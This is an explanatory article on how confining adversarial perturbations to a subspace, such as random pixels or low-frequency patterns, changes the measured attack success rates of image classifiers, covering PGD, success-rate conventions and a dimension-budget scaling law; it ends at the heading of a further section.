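# How restricting perturbations to a subspace changes measured adversarial attack success

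## What an attack success rate measures

An adversarial attack adds a small, deliberately computed change to the input of a machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it can make the classifier label a dog as a toaster. Researchers measure how vulnerable a model is by running an attack on a set of test images and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack works.

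Many attacks search only some of the possible changes to an input. Some alter only a few pixels, and others use only smooth patterns. Sometimes the restriction reflects a real limit on the attacker. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 500 input values, of which an attacker can probably change only 50, as may happen when a system combines several kinds of data. In other cases the attacker chooses the restriction because a smaller space is quicker to search. Either way, the allowed changes lie in a subspace V, a set that contains every sum and multiple of its members.

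Restricting perturbations to a subspace can lower or raise the measured success rate, even though it only takes options away from the attacker. Whether a change in the rate reflects the model or only how the rate was measured depends on what the rate counts.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Let x be the image, y its correct class and δ the perturbation, which is the change the attack adds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls x + δ an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The distance condition is based on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so any answer other than y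 is an error.

Distance needs a norm, a rule that turns the n numbers in δ into one size. Three norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ1 norm, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, is the total amount of change.
- The ℓ2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is ordinary geometric length.
- The ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm. A common setting is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps. If all 150,528 values change by that much, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A perturbation that only changes one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms. That is almost 32 times the ℓ∞ budget but less than a tenth of an ℓ2 budget of 12.2.

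The perturbation set P contains every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which x + δ is still a valid image, with values between 0 and 1. A full-space attack searches all of P, while a restricted attack searches only P_V, the part of P that lies in the subspace V. If V has dimension d, the dimension ratio d/n is the fraction of the input space's dimensions that the attacker has kept.

### Counting successes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, defines the attack success rate at budget ε as the share of all test inputs for which the attack produces a misclassified input within distance ε of the original. Robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is 1 minus this rate. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary (clean) accuracy, so inputs the model got wrong before any attack count as successes. Godfrey and colleagues count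 successes the same way.

Studies differ on whether the model must classify an image correctly before the attack, as Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) starts from images that the model classifies correctly. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) ignores the true labels and tests whether a perturbation changes the model's prediction.

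The difference is not small. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of those 800. Counted over all images the success rate is 60%, because the 200 earlier errors come on top. Counted over the correctly classified images it is 50%. In general, with clean accuracy a,

rate over all inputs = (1 − a) + a × rate over correctly classified inputs.

A gap of ten percentage points between two attacks on the correctly classified images also shrinks to eight over the whole test set. These figures are not enough to calculate the success rate under the third convention, which counts any changed prediction as a success, because that rate also depends on how many of the 200 wrong predictions change.

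### How PGD searches

A perturbation set for a colour photograph is far too large to test every point. Attacks therefore search for perturbations that increase the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of n slopes, one per input value, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

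The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value up or down by ε in a single step, according to the sign of its slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) built on it.

1. Choose a starting perturbation, usually a random point in the perturbation set.
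2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Normalise it. For an ℓ∞ budget, replace each entry of g by its sign; for an ℓ2 budget, divide g by its length.
4. Add γ times the result to δ, where γ is the step size.
5. Project, that is, move δ to the nearest point within the budget. For ℓ∞ this means cutting every entry back to between −ε and ε. For ℓ2 it means shrinking δ to length ε if it has become longer.
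6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, and clip the final image to valid values. Many evaluations then restart from other random points.

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that each of the two versions of step 3 gives the best direction of movement for the shape of its budget.

One way to restrict PGD to a subspace V is to project the gradient onto V before each step. With an ℓ2 budget, this keeps the perturbation in V, because shrinking a vector does not take it out of V. With an ℓ∞ budget, the result depends on V. If V consists of a chosen group of pixels, taking signs and clipping to the budget leave the other pixels at zero, so the perturbation stays in V. If V consists of smooth patterns, taking signs turns a smooth gradient into blocks with sharp edges, which no longer lie in V. Clipping to valid pixel values can also move the perturbation out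 of V under either norm. So "restricted to V" may describe the gradient in one study and the final perturbation in another.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the set, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based methods were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

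The same paper also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training. Each training step attacks the current model, then adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. Formally, training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of the maximum loss over P. The perturbation set used in training therefore determines which changes the model learns to resist. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

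### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's gradients, because the attacker computes the perturbation on their own source model and then tries it on the target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

Query attacks use only the target's outputs on inputs that the attacker submits. If the target returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing an image slightly in many directions and observing how the score changes each time. If it returns only the chosen class, the attack is harder because the attacker has only those decisions to work from. Guo and colleagues estimate that attacking a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes around 10,000 to 100,000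 queries, whereas a white-box attack may need as few as ten gradients. The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows with the number of input values, which is the main reason query attackers became interested in subspaces.

### Low-frequency perturbations

The most common subspace in this literature comes from image compression. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG uses, writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. For one row of 224 pixels, wave number j has the value cos[π/224 × (i + ½) × j] at pixel i, with i and j both running from 0 to 223. Wave 0 is constant, wave 1 goes through half a cycle across the row, and wave 223 changes sign at almost every pixel. In two dimensions, each wave is the product of a horizontal wave and a vertical one, so each colour channel has 224 × 224 waves. Each wave has a coefficient, which is its strength in the image.

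With the usual scaling, the transform loses no information and preserves ℓ2 length. An attacker can therefore choose coefficients instead of pixel values under the same ℓ2 budget, then transform back at the end. The transform does not preserve the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a perturbation consisting only of the constant wave with coefficient 1 has an ℓ2 length of 1 in both representations, but its ℓ∞ norm is 1 in coefficients and 1/224 in pixels.

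A low-frequency mask keeps the coefficients of the slow waves and sets all others to zero. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, waves 0 to 27, leaves 28 × 28 coefficients per colour channel, or 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of the original 150,528. The fastest remaining wave takes about 17 pixels to complete a cycle, so the perturbations look like soft blotches with no fine grain. Guo and colleagues label this mask r = 1/8, after the share kept in each direction. The dimension ratio d/n is the square of that, 1/64.

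Some attacks use a frequency mask without strictly restricting the perturbation to the frequencies it selects. Kouni and colleagues describe a common method that uses the mask to compute the gradient but still projects onto the ordinary norm ball. They criticise the mismatch between how such attacks build a perturbation and what the constraint allows. With an ℓ∞ budget, such an attack favours certain frequencies but does not stay within them.

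### Possible, found and transferred success

An attack success rate can refer to three different quantities.

The best possible success rate for a perturbation set P, written S*(P), is the share of inputs for which some perturbation δ in P makes the model err, whether or not an attack finds it. It is a property of the model, the data and the set.

An experiment reports the success that a particular search found, which is only a lower bound on how often the model can be fooled. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains that a successful attack shows the model can be fooled on that input, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack reaches the model's "obscurity"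 to that attack. This difference can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classification, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10% at the same budget by using a stronger search.

One can compute S* exactly for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated a network's arithmetic into linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables that record whether each unit is switched on. A solver then searches the entire perturbation set. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is none, the model is provably robust for that input and that set (*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, 2025). Tjeng and colleagues could therefore compare PGD's results with the exact ones.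 The table shows their results for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to withstand the ℓ∞ budget in its row. All figures are shares of the whole test set and include digits that the network got wrong without an attack.

| Budget ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
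| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed little at the smallest budget but almost ten percentage points at the largest. If we count only the digits that the network classified correctly before the attack, the last row becomes 17.7% found out of a possible 30.9%, so PGD found fewer than six in ten of the possible successes. It was most likely to miss an input when the smallest perturbation that worked was nearly as large as the budget. These networks are small, and nobody has comparable exact figures for large image classifiers.

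Measured success also depends on implementation details unrelated to the model. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of them had found, with 100% for a perfect match. No attack reached 100%. On ImageNet models with the ℓ∞ norm, one implementation of APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, scored 97%, while another scored 39.1%. The two used different loss functions by default.

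The success rate of a transfer attack measures something different because the attacker optimises on the source model. Even a perfect search there may fall far short of the best possible success rate on the target. Uesato and colleagues stress that the outcome depends heavily on how similar the two models are, and that resisting one transfer attack may be little evidence of general robustness. A transferred perturbation still lies in P, so its success rate is also a lower bound on S*(P) for the target.

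### Why a smaller set cannot raise the best possible success

Fix a model, a norm and a budget ε. For a given input, let s(P) be 1 if some perturbation in P makes the model misclassify it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose s(P_V) = 1 for the restricted set. Then some δ in P_V works. Every member of P_V is also a member of P, so the same δ is available to the full-space attack, and s(P) = 1 too. Hence s(P_V) ≤ s(P) for every single input, and averaging over the test set gives the nesting inequality:

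S*(P_V) ≤ S*(P).

Dohmatob and colleagues state the same fact in terms of sets of inputs. The points that a perturbation of size ε within V can push across the decision boundary are a subset of those that an unrestricted perturbation of size ε can push across it. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applies the argument to the norm ball, which is only part of the set of changes one might allow. It writes the inequality as strict, but containment alone does not prove this, since the smaller set may contain a working perturbation for every input that the larger set has one for.

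The inequality applies to the success that is possible, but experiments measure the success that an attack finds, so a restricted attack can score higher than a full-space one. Suppose a restricted white-box attack breaks 62% of the test inputs and a full-space white-box attack breaks 55%, with the same model, inputs, norm, budget and way of counting. Then 62% ≤ S*(P_V) ≤ S*(P), so the full-space search must have missed working perturbations for at least 7% of the inputs. Its estimate of 45% robust accuracy is therefore at least 7 percentage points too high. This error is an evaluation artefact, because it comes from the attack and a better search would remove it without any change to the model.

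Overall success rates can hide some of the full-space attack's misses, because the proof applies to each input separately. A restricted attack with a lower overall rate may still break some inputs that the full-space attack did not, and for each of these inputs, this proves that the full-space attack missed a successful perturbation.

The only other explanation is that the restricted attack could use perturbations that the full-space attack could not. If it had a larger budget, or a budget in another norm, or if its perturbations left the full-space set during the computation, P_V is no longer part of P and the inequality does not apply. Carlini and colleagues recommend two checks based on the same reasoning. Success should never fall when the budget grows, and white-box attacks should do better than attacks with less access. If either check fails, they suspect a problem with the attack before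 concluding that the defence works.

Restricted and full-space attacks can differ in measured success for four reasons. First, for some inputs, every working perturbation lies outside the subspace V. Second, a restriction can reduce how large a perturbation the same budget allows. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker who may alter only a tenth of the values in a 224×224 image can reach an ℓ2 length of about 3.8, compared with 12.2 for the full image. At a fixed norm and budget, these two effects can lower the best possible success rate but not raise it.

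A smaller space may be easier to search, because working perturbations are denser in it or because following the gradient works better within it. This raises the share of inputs for which the attack finds a working perturbation without changing the share for which one exists. A restriction can also change how well perturbations transfer to other models. A restricted transfer attack may succeed more often than a full-space one even if both searches were perfect on the source model, since neither was optimising for the target model.

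## Attacks confined to randomly chosen pixels

A randomly chosen subspace has no special connection to the model under attack, so if an attack succeeds less often inside one, the drop comes from the number of dimensions removed rather than from which ones were removed. Random subspaces are therefore a useful baseline for judging the carefully chosen subspaces that most restricted attacks use. Godfrey and colleagues measured this baseline in 2023 and found that a single formula, which combines the perturbation budget with the dimension ratio d/n, accounts for almost all of the difference between restricted and full-space attacks.

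### The experiment

The researchers attacked three image classifiers, all with ordinary training. The first was a small network for MNIST, with 784 input values and 98.95% accuracy before any attack. The others came from the widely used ResNet family: a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 input values, 91.72% accuracy) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (150,528 input values, 72.84% accuracy). For each budget ε and each dimension d, they did the following:

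1. For each test image, draw d of the n input values at random.
2. Run PGD for 16 steps from the unchanged image, altering only those d values.
3. Record whether the model misclassifies the result.

The grid had 32 budgets and 32 dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each for ImageNet. For ImageNet, the researchers used a random 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images. They ran every attack with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The ImageNet success rate starts at about 27% even for a tiny budget, because images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes.

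Drawing new values for every image averages out lucky and unlucky choices. The team also planned to reshuffle the subspaces between runs to show how much the results vary, but a coding mistake prevented this, so the main plots have no error bars.

### One curve for every dimension

At a fixed budget, success fell as the attacker lost dimensions, but it dropped significantly only below a dimension ratio of about 10%. The more informative result appears when success is plotted against the budget, with one curve for each dimension. All the curves have the same shape, and those for smaller subspaces are stretched towards larger budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget, the curves almost coincide if the horizontal axis shows ε × d/n instead of ε. With an ℓ2 budget, they almost coincide if it shows ε × √(d/n). Both are cases of one law, in which success depends on the budget and the dimension only through

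ε (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the number in the name of the norm. For ℓ∞, p is infinite and q = 1. For ℓ2, both are 2. The law doesn't give the success rate itself, which still depends on the model and the data. It gives the budgets at which attacks of different dimensions should do equally well:

| Share of input values the attacker may change | ℓ∞ budget for equal success | ℓ2 budget for equal success |
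|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8/255 | 1 |
| 25% | 32/255 | 2 |
| 10% | 80/255 | 3.16 |
| 1% | 800/255 | 10 |

The last ℓ∞ entry is impossible, because pixel values only run from 0 to 255/255. Even at 80/255 this range restricts the attacker, who cannot darken a pixel by 80 steps if its value is 50. The law ignores these limits, so it should become less accurate as the budgets grow.

The law also explains the 10% threshold, which depends on the model and the budget. Under ℓ∞, an attacker who can change a tenth of the values with a budget of 8/255 should do as well as a full-space attacker with a budget of 0.8/255. If the full-space attack already succeeds on nearly every image at 0.8/255, the restriction barely lowers the success rate. If the full-space success rate climbs steadily between 0.8/255 and 8/255, as one would expect for an adversarially trained model, the same restriction lowers it a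 great deal.

### Deriving the law from a linear classifier

Godfrey and colleagues derive the law from a simple model, a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score w·x + b for an input x, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the class. To change the class, a perturbation must move the score by at least |w·x + b|.

Suppose the attacker may change only d of the values. Let U be the n × d matrix that puts d numbers z into the chosen positions and zeros everywhere else, so that δ = Uz. Then Uᵀw is the list of weights at the chosen positions, and the score changes by (Uᵀw)·z. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits this change:

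|(Uᵀw)·z| ≤ ‖Uᵀw‖_q × ‖z‖_p.

The best choice of z reaches the limit exactly. Under ℓ∞, the best attack moves every chosen value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the chosen |wᵢ|. Under ℓ2, it changes each value in proportion to its weight. The size of the smallest perturbation in V that reaches the decision boundary, known as the margin inside V, is therefore

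|w·x + b| / ‖Uᵀw‖_q.

The remaining step is to average over random choices of V. Each weight has a chance of d/n of being among the chosen ones, so the sum of |wᵢ|^q over the chosen positions is on average d/n times the sum over all positions. Taking the q-th root gives ‖Uᵀw‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q. An attack with budget ε then succeeds if

|w·x + b| ≤ ε (d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q.

Success depends on the budget and the dimension only through the product ε(d/n)^(1/q), because every other term in this condition depends only on the model or the image.

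The budget an attacker needs can depend heavily on which values are chosen. If the weights are 3, −4, 1 and 2 and the score is 1, an ℓ∞ attacker who can change all four values needs a budget of 1/10. With two random values, the sum of the chosen |wᵢ| is 5 on average, which corresponds to a budget of 1/5. But an attacker who gets the weights 3 and −4 needs only 1/7, while one who gets 1 and 2 needs 1/3. With thousands of values, these differences mostly cancel unless a few weights are far larger than the rest. If a single value determined the score, a random subset would either contain it or not, and the curves would no longer be stretched copies of one another. The curves' close agreement in the experiments suggests that these networks' sensitivity is spread over many input values.

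The two norms have different exponents because restricting an ℓ∞ attack to a subspace weakens it in two ways. First, it reduces alignment, which is the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace. For a linear classifier the gradient is w, and a random V has an alignment of about √(d/n). An ℓ2 attack is weakened only in this way, because the attacker can still use the full length ε. Under ℓ∞, the perturbation also becomes shorter, with an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d instead of ε√n. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, uses the same conversion to set its ℓ2 budgets. Under ℓ∞, the two factors of √(d/n) multiply to d/n.

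### The ℓ2 theorem of 2016

The ℓ2 half of the law is older. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the smallest perturbation that changes a model's prediction is about √(n/d) times as long when it must lie in a random subspace as it is in the full space. Their subspaces were randomly rotated, so each direction in them mixes all the pixels.

For a linear classifier, the proof relies on the fact that projecting any fixed vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace preserves about d/n of its squared length. For two classes and at least 250 dimensions, the theorem puts the factor within about 13% of √(n/d) with probability at least 90%.

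Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so the theorem for them needs an extra condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. The radius of this ball must be at least about 5n/d times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that is 500 times the distance. The condition becomes stricter as the subspace shrinks because the perturbation has to be larger, and the boundary can curve more over that distance. When the condition holds, for subspaces of reasonable size, the smallest perturbation is between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the √(n/d) prediction.

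This curvature is hard to measure in a space with 150,000 dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. They also tested the prediction directly on four networks, using 1,000 random images for each and a new subspace for every image. The table shows their results converted to the average factor by which the smallest perturbation grew. LeNet is a small early image network, and the two VGG networks are larger ones for ImageNet.

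| Dimension ratio | Predicted factor | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.18 | 6.24 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The averages stay within 10% of the prediction throughout. Individual images vary more, especially on MNIST, where a hundredth of the input space is only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation reaches a third of the predicted factor. A weakness is that the researchers searched for the smallest perturbations with an iterative method similar to DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the model as linear. The factors are therefore ratios of the sizes this search found, using the same approximation as the theory.

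The theorem implies the law for success rates, because if the smallest working perturbation for every image grows by a factor of √(n/d), a restricted attack with budget ε breaks the same share of images as a full-space attack with budget ε√(d/n). Godfrey and colleagues confirmed this law and extended it to ℓ∞. They also repeated the ℓ2 experiment on MNIST with randomly rotated subspaces, this time with error bars from five runs, and the results were similar to those for random pixels.

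A subspace with a single random direction is the extreme case, where an attack amounts to adding random noise. For an ImageNet image, the predicted factor is √150,528, or about 388. With ten random directions to combine, it falls to about 123. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, on several datasets and models, random perturbations changed the label only after many attempts, and only at a much larger size than the smallest adversarial perturbation for the same image.

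Fawzi and colleagues also tried a partly random subspace, made up of all combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had 1/228 of the dimensions of the full space. A perturbation made of these words changed the model's answer without visibly changing the image. In a random subspace of that size, the perturbation is predicted to need to be only about 15 times as large as in the full space, which can still be too faint to see if the original perturbation is small enough.

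Godfrey and colleagues take the law as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave almost linearly around each input. A rival explanation is that in high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to a decision boundary. They compared their results with a formula based on that explanation, from a 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the formula's prediction depends only on ε, not on the dimension. Godfrey's team did not call this a contradiction, because the formula comes from a chain of inequalities and slightly different approximations might change it.

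Two papers bear on the dispute. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the input space real image classes occupy, and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. With their measured values, Shafahi and colleagues' bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it no longer predicts anything. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in many convolutional networks with random weights. The step has an ℓ2 length of around ‖x‖/√n, which is about as small as possible. A nearly linear function would behave this way, but the proof does not cover trained networks.

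### Why the law fails for ℓ1

The law fails for an ℓ1 budget. In that case p = 1 and q is infinite, so the factor (d/n)^(1/q) equals 1 and the law implies that restricting the attack to fewer dimensions does not weaken it. But in the linear model, an ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the one value with the largest weight. The strength of an attack confined to a random subset therefore depends on the largest weight in that subset, and an average over the weights is a poor guide to their maximum.

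When many values are chosen, the largest weight among them is usually close to the largest overall. On MNIST, the curves for dimension ratios above about 10% moved close together, but attacks in smaller subspaces succeeded less often. Godfrey and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution and estimating how the expected maximum depends on the number of draws. They estimated that an attacker with 10% of the 784 MNIST pixels needs a budget about 1.3 times as large as in the full space, and one with 1% about 2.1 times. The correction worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but was too strong for somewhat larger ones.

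The attack itself may be part of the problem. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measured success fell at the largest ℓ1 budgets. It should never fall as the budget grows, so the researchers suspected their optimiser. They also tried the step that is best under the linear theory, which changes only the value with the steepest slope. This worked about as well as their original step at small budgets but poorly at large ones, and it failed on ImageNet. With 16 steps it can change at most 16 of 150,528 values, which probably leaves too much of the space unexplored.

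### Why other subspaces can behave differently under ℓ∞

The derivation assumes that z and δ = Uz have the same norm. For ℓ2, this is true in any subspace if the columns of U are orthonormal. For every other norm, it is true only if V is a selection of input values. The ℓ∞ law therefore applies to random pixels but need not apply to smooth patterns or any other basis.

The constant wave of the DCT forms a subspace of just one dimension, but a perturbation in it can change all 150,528 values by 8/255 and reach an ℓ2 length of 12.2, the same as in the full space. A perturbation of a single pixel value can only reach 0.03. The low-frequency mask that keeps 2,352 coefficients contains the constant wave, so it also allows a length of 12.2, whereas 2,352 random pixel values allow 1.5. Applying the pixel law to a low-frequency attack would therefore underestimate the attack.

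Randomly rotated subspaces should lie between these cases. No published result seems to cover them under ℓ∞, but a rough calculation with the linear model gives the scaling. Let Pw be the projection of w onto V, whose length is about √(d/n) ‖w‖₂.

- No perturbation in V can change the score by more than ‖Pw‖₂ times its own length. Within the ℓ∞ budget that length is at most ε√n, so the change is at most ε√n × √(d/n) ‖w‖₂.
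- One possible attack is to take Pw itself and scale it until its largest entry equals ε. The entries of Pw are spread roughly like a bell curve, and the largest of 150,528 such numbers is about 4.5 times the typical size. This attack therefore achieves about 1/4.5 of the upper limit.
- The full-space attack changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is about 0.8 × ε√n ‖w‖₂ if the weights also follow a bell curve.

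Dividing the first two results by the third shows that the best restricted attack achieves between 0.28√(d/n) and 1.25√(d/n) of the full-space change, so the scaling is close to √(d/n) rather than d/n. Going from 10% of the dimensions to 1% should therefore require a budget about three times as large, compared with ten times for random pixels. Godfrey and colleagues tested rotated subspaces only with ℓ2 budgets, so they did not check this prediction.

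### Perturbations that never reached their budget

Comparing dimensions is only fair if every attack can use its whole budget. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes were too small for PGD to do this, which left the perturbation much smaller than ε.

If PGD starts from the unchanged image and takes T steps of length γ, the perturbation reaches length γT only if all the steps point in the same direction. If the direction changes as in a random walk, the expected length is closer to γ√T. With 16 steps of length ε/16, that is a quarter of the budget ε. According to the scaling law, using a quarter of the budget has the same effect as losing three quarters of the pixel values under ℓ∞, or fifteen sixteenths under ℓ2, so the effect of too short a step can be mistaken for that of losing dimensions.

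The researchers chose their step sizes to avoid this. For ℓ2 they used γ = 2ε/√T, which is half the budget when T = 16. For ℓ∞ they used

γ = 2ε / (√T × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This term estimates how far the largest of d random walks gets. It is about 4.36 for a full ImageNet image, which gives steps of 0.115ε, and it decreases slowly as d gets smaller. The formula treats successive gradients as independent, an assumption the team itself called "almost certainly quite false" but useful in practice.

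A fixed step size causes particular problems when restricted attacks get larger budgets to compensate for their lost dimensions. Sixteen steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 32/255. That easily covers a full-space ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it is well short of the 80/255 that an attack on a tenth of the pixel values needs for equal success. The restricted attack would look weaker than it is because of how it was evaluated.

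*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial charts, still uses short steps, running PGD for ten steps of ε/10 from the clean image. A pixel value reaches the limit of ε only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the value ends at 0.8ε. The gradients may have been consistent, in which case the attack may not have missed anything. Repeating it with larger steps would show whether the step size matters.

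The ℓ∞ attack of Godfrey and colleagues has a different weakness, because it divides the whole perturbation by a common factor so that the largest entry equals ε. Standard PGD clips only the values that exceed ε. If ε is 8/255 and an update produces changes of 10, 6, −4 and 2 brightness levels, clipping gives 8, 6, −4 and 2, while rescaling gives 8, 4.8, −3.2 and 1.6. The rescaled perturbation is still within the budget, so every success is genuine, but the attack is weaker than it could be because the best ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear model has every value at the limit.

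It is hard to tell how much this weakens the attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) offers a partial comparison on a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training. After seven steps of standard PGD, 86.9% of pixels had reached the limit of 8/255, and robust accuracy was 43.19%. With a version that uses the raw gradient instead of its signs, 59.1% of pixels had reached the limit, and robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 44.54%. A third version was stronger than standard PGD with 70.6% of pixels at the limit. An attack can therefore be strong even when many pixels are below the limit, though none of these versions used rescaling.

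The weakness affects the scaling law only if it depends on d. If every attack loses the same fraction of its effective budget, all the curves shift together and still coincide. The step-size rule does introduce some dependence on d, because it only ensures that the largest value reaches ε. In a pure random walk, a typical value would reach about 0.46ε in the full ImageNet space and 0.62ε in a random 1% of it. That would favour the restricted attack by a factor of about 1.4, which is small compared with the hundredfold difference in budget that the law predicts between them. The scaling is therefore probably sound, but the ℓ∞ success rates may be too low.

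### Later evidence

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with other types of classifier or with adversarially trained models. The closest follow-up, Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), concerns language models. Fort changed the numbers that represent the first tokens (pieces of text) inside a model to force it to produce a chosen continuation. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, control over all the numbers for one token was enough to dictate about 128 tokens of output. When Fort changed only a random half, quarter or eighth of these numbers, the length of the continuation fell in proportion. This resembles the ℓ∞ law but does not test it, because Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation and measured how much output an attacker can control rather than how large a change is needed.

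Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) varied the number of input values instead of the subspace. They trained separate models on the same pictures at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400, then measured the distortion needed to make each model misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Higher resolutions generally required less distortion per pixel. For one adversarially trained network, tested on photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change fell about thirtyfold from the lowest resolution to the highest. But the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. Whether high-resolution images are easier to attack therefore depends on whether distortion is measured per pixel or in total. Because each resolution has its own model, the comparison also cannot isolate the effect of restricting an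 attack on a single model.

The law's practical use is also limited because it describes an average over random choices of inputs. When an attacker can change only 50 of a model's 500 inputs, Godfrey and colleagues suggest estimating the risk by testing a full-space attack and rescaling its budget. That works if the 50 inputs are typical, but the estimate will be too low if they all come from one sensor that the model relies on heavily.

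Attackers who can choose their pixels also do better than the law suggests. In a linear model whose weights follow a bell curve, the largest tenth of the weights by magnitude makes up 26% of ‖w‖₁, while a random tenth makes up 10%. Matching the success of an 8/255 attack on all values therefore takes an ℓ∞ budget of about 31/255 on the values with the largest weights, compared with 80/255 on a random tenth. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that chooses which 50 of the 50,176 pixels (about 0.1%) to change in a 224×224 image. Its illustrations show six images on which this attack fooled a ResNet-50 while two other attacks with the same pixel limit failed. The perturbations it searches do not form a subspace, since the sum of two 50-pixel changes can affect 100 pixels. But they include every perturbation of any fixed set of 50 pixels, so the best possible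 success is at least as high as for any random choice.

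## Attacks confined to directions the model is sensitive to

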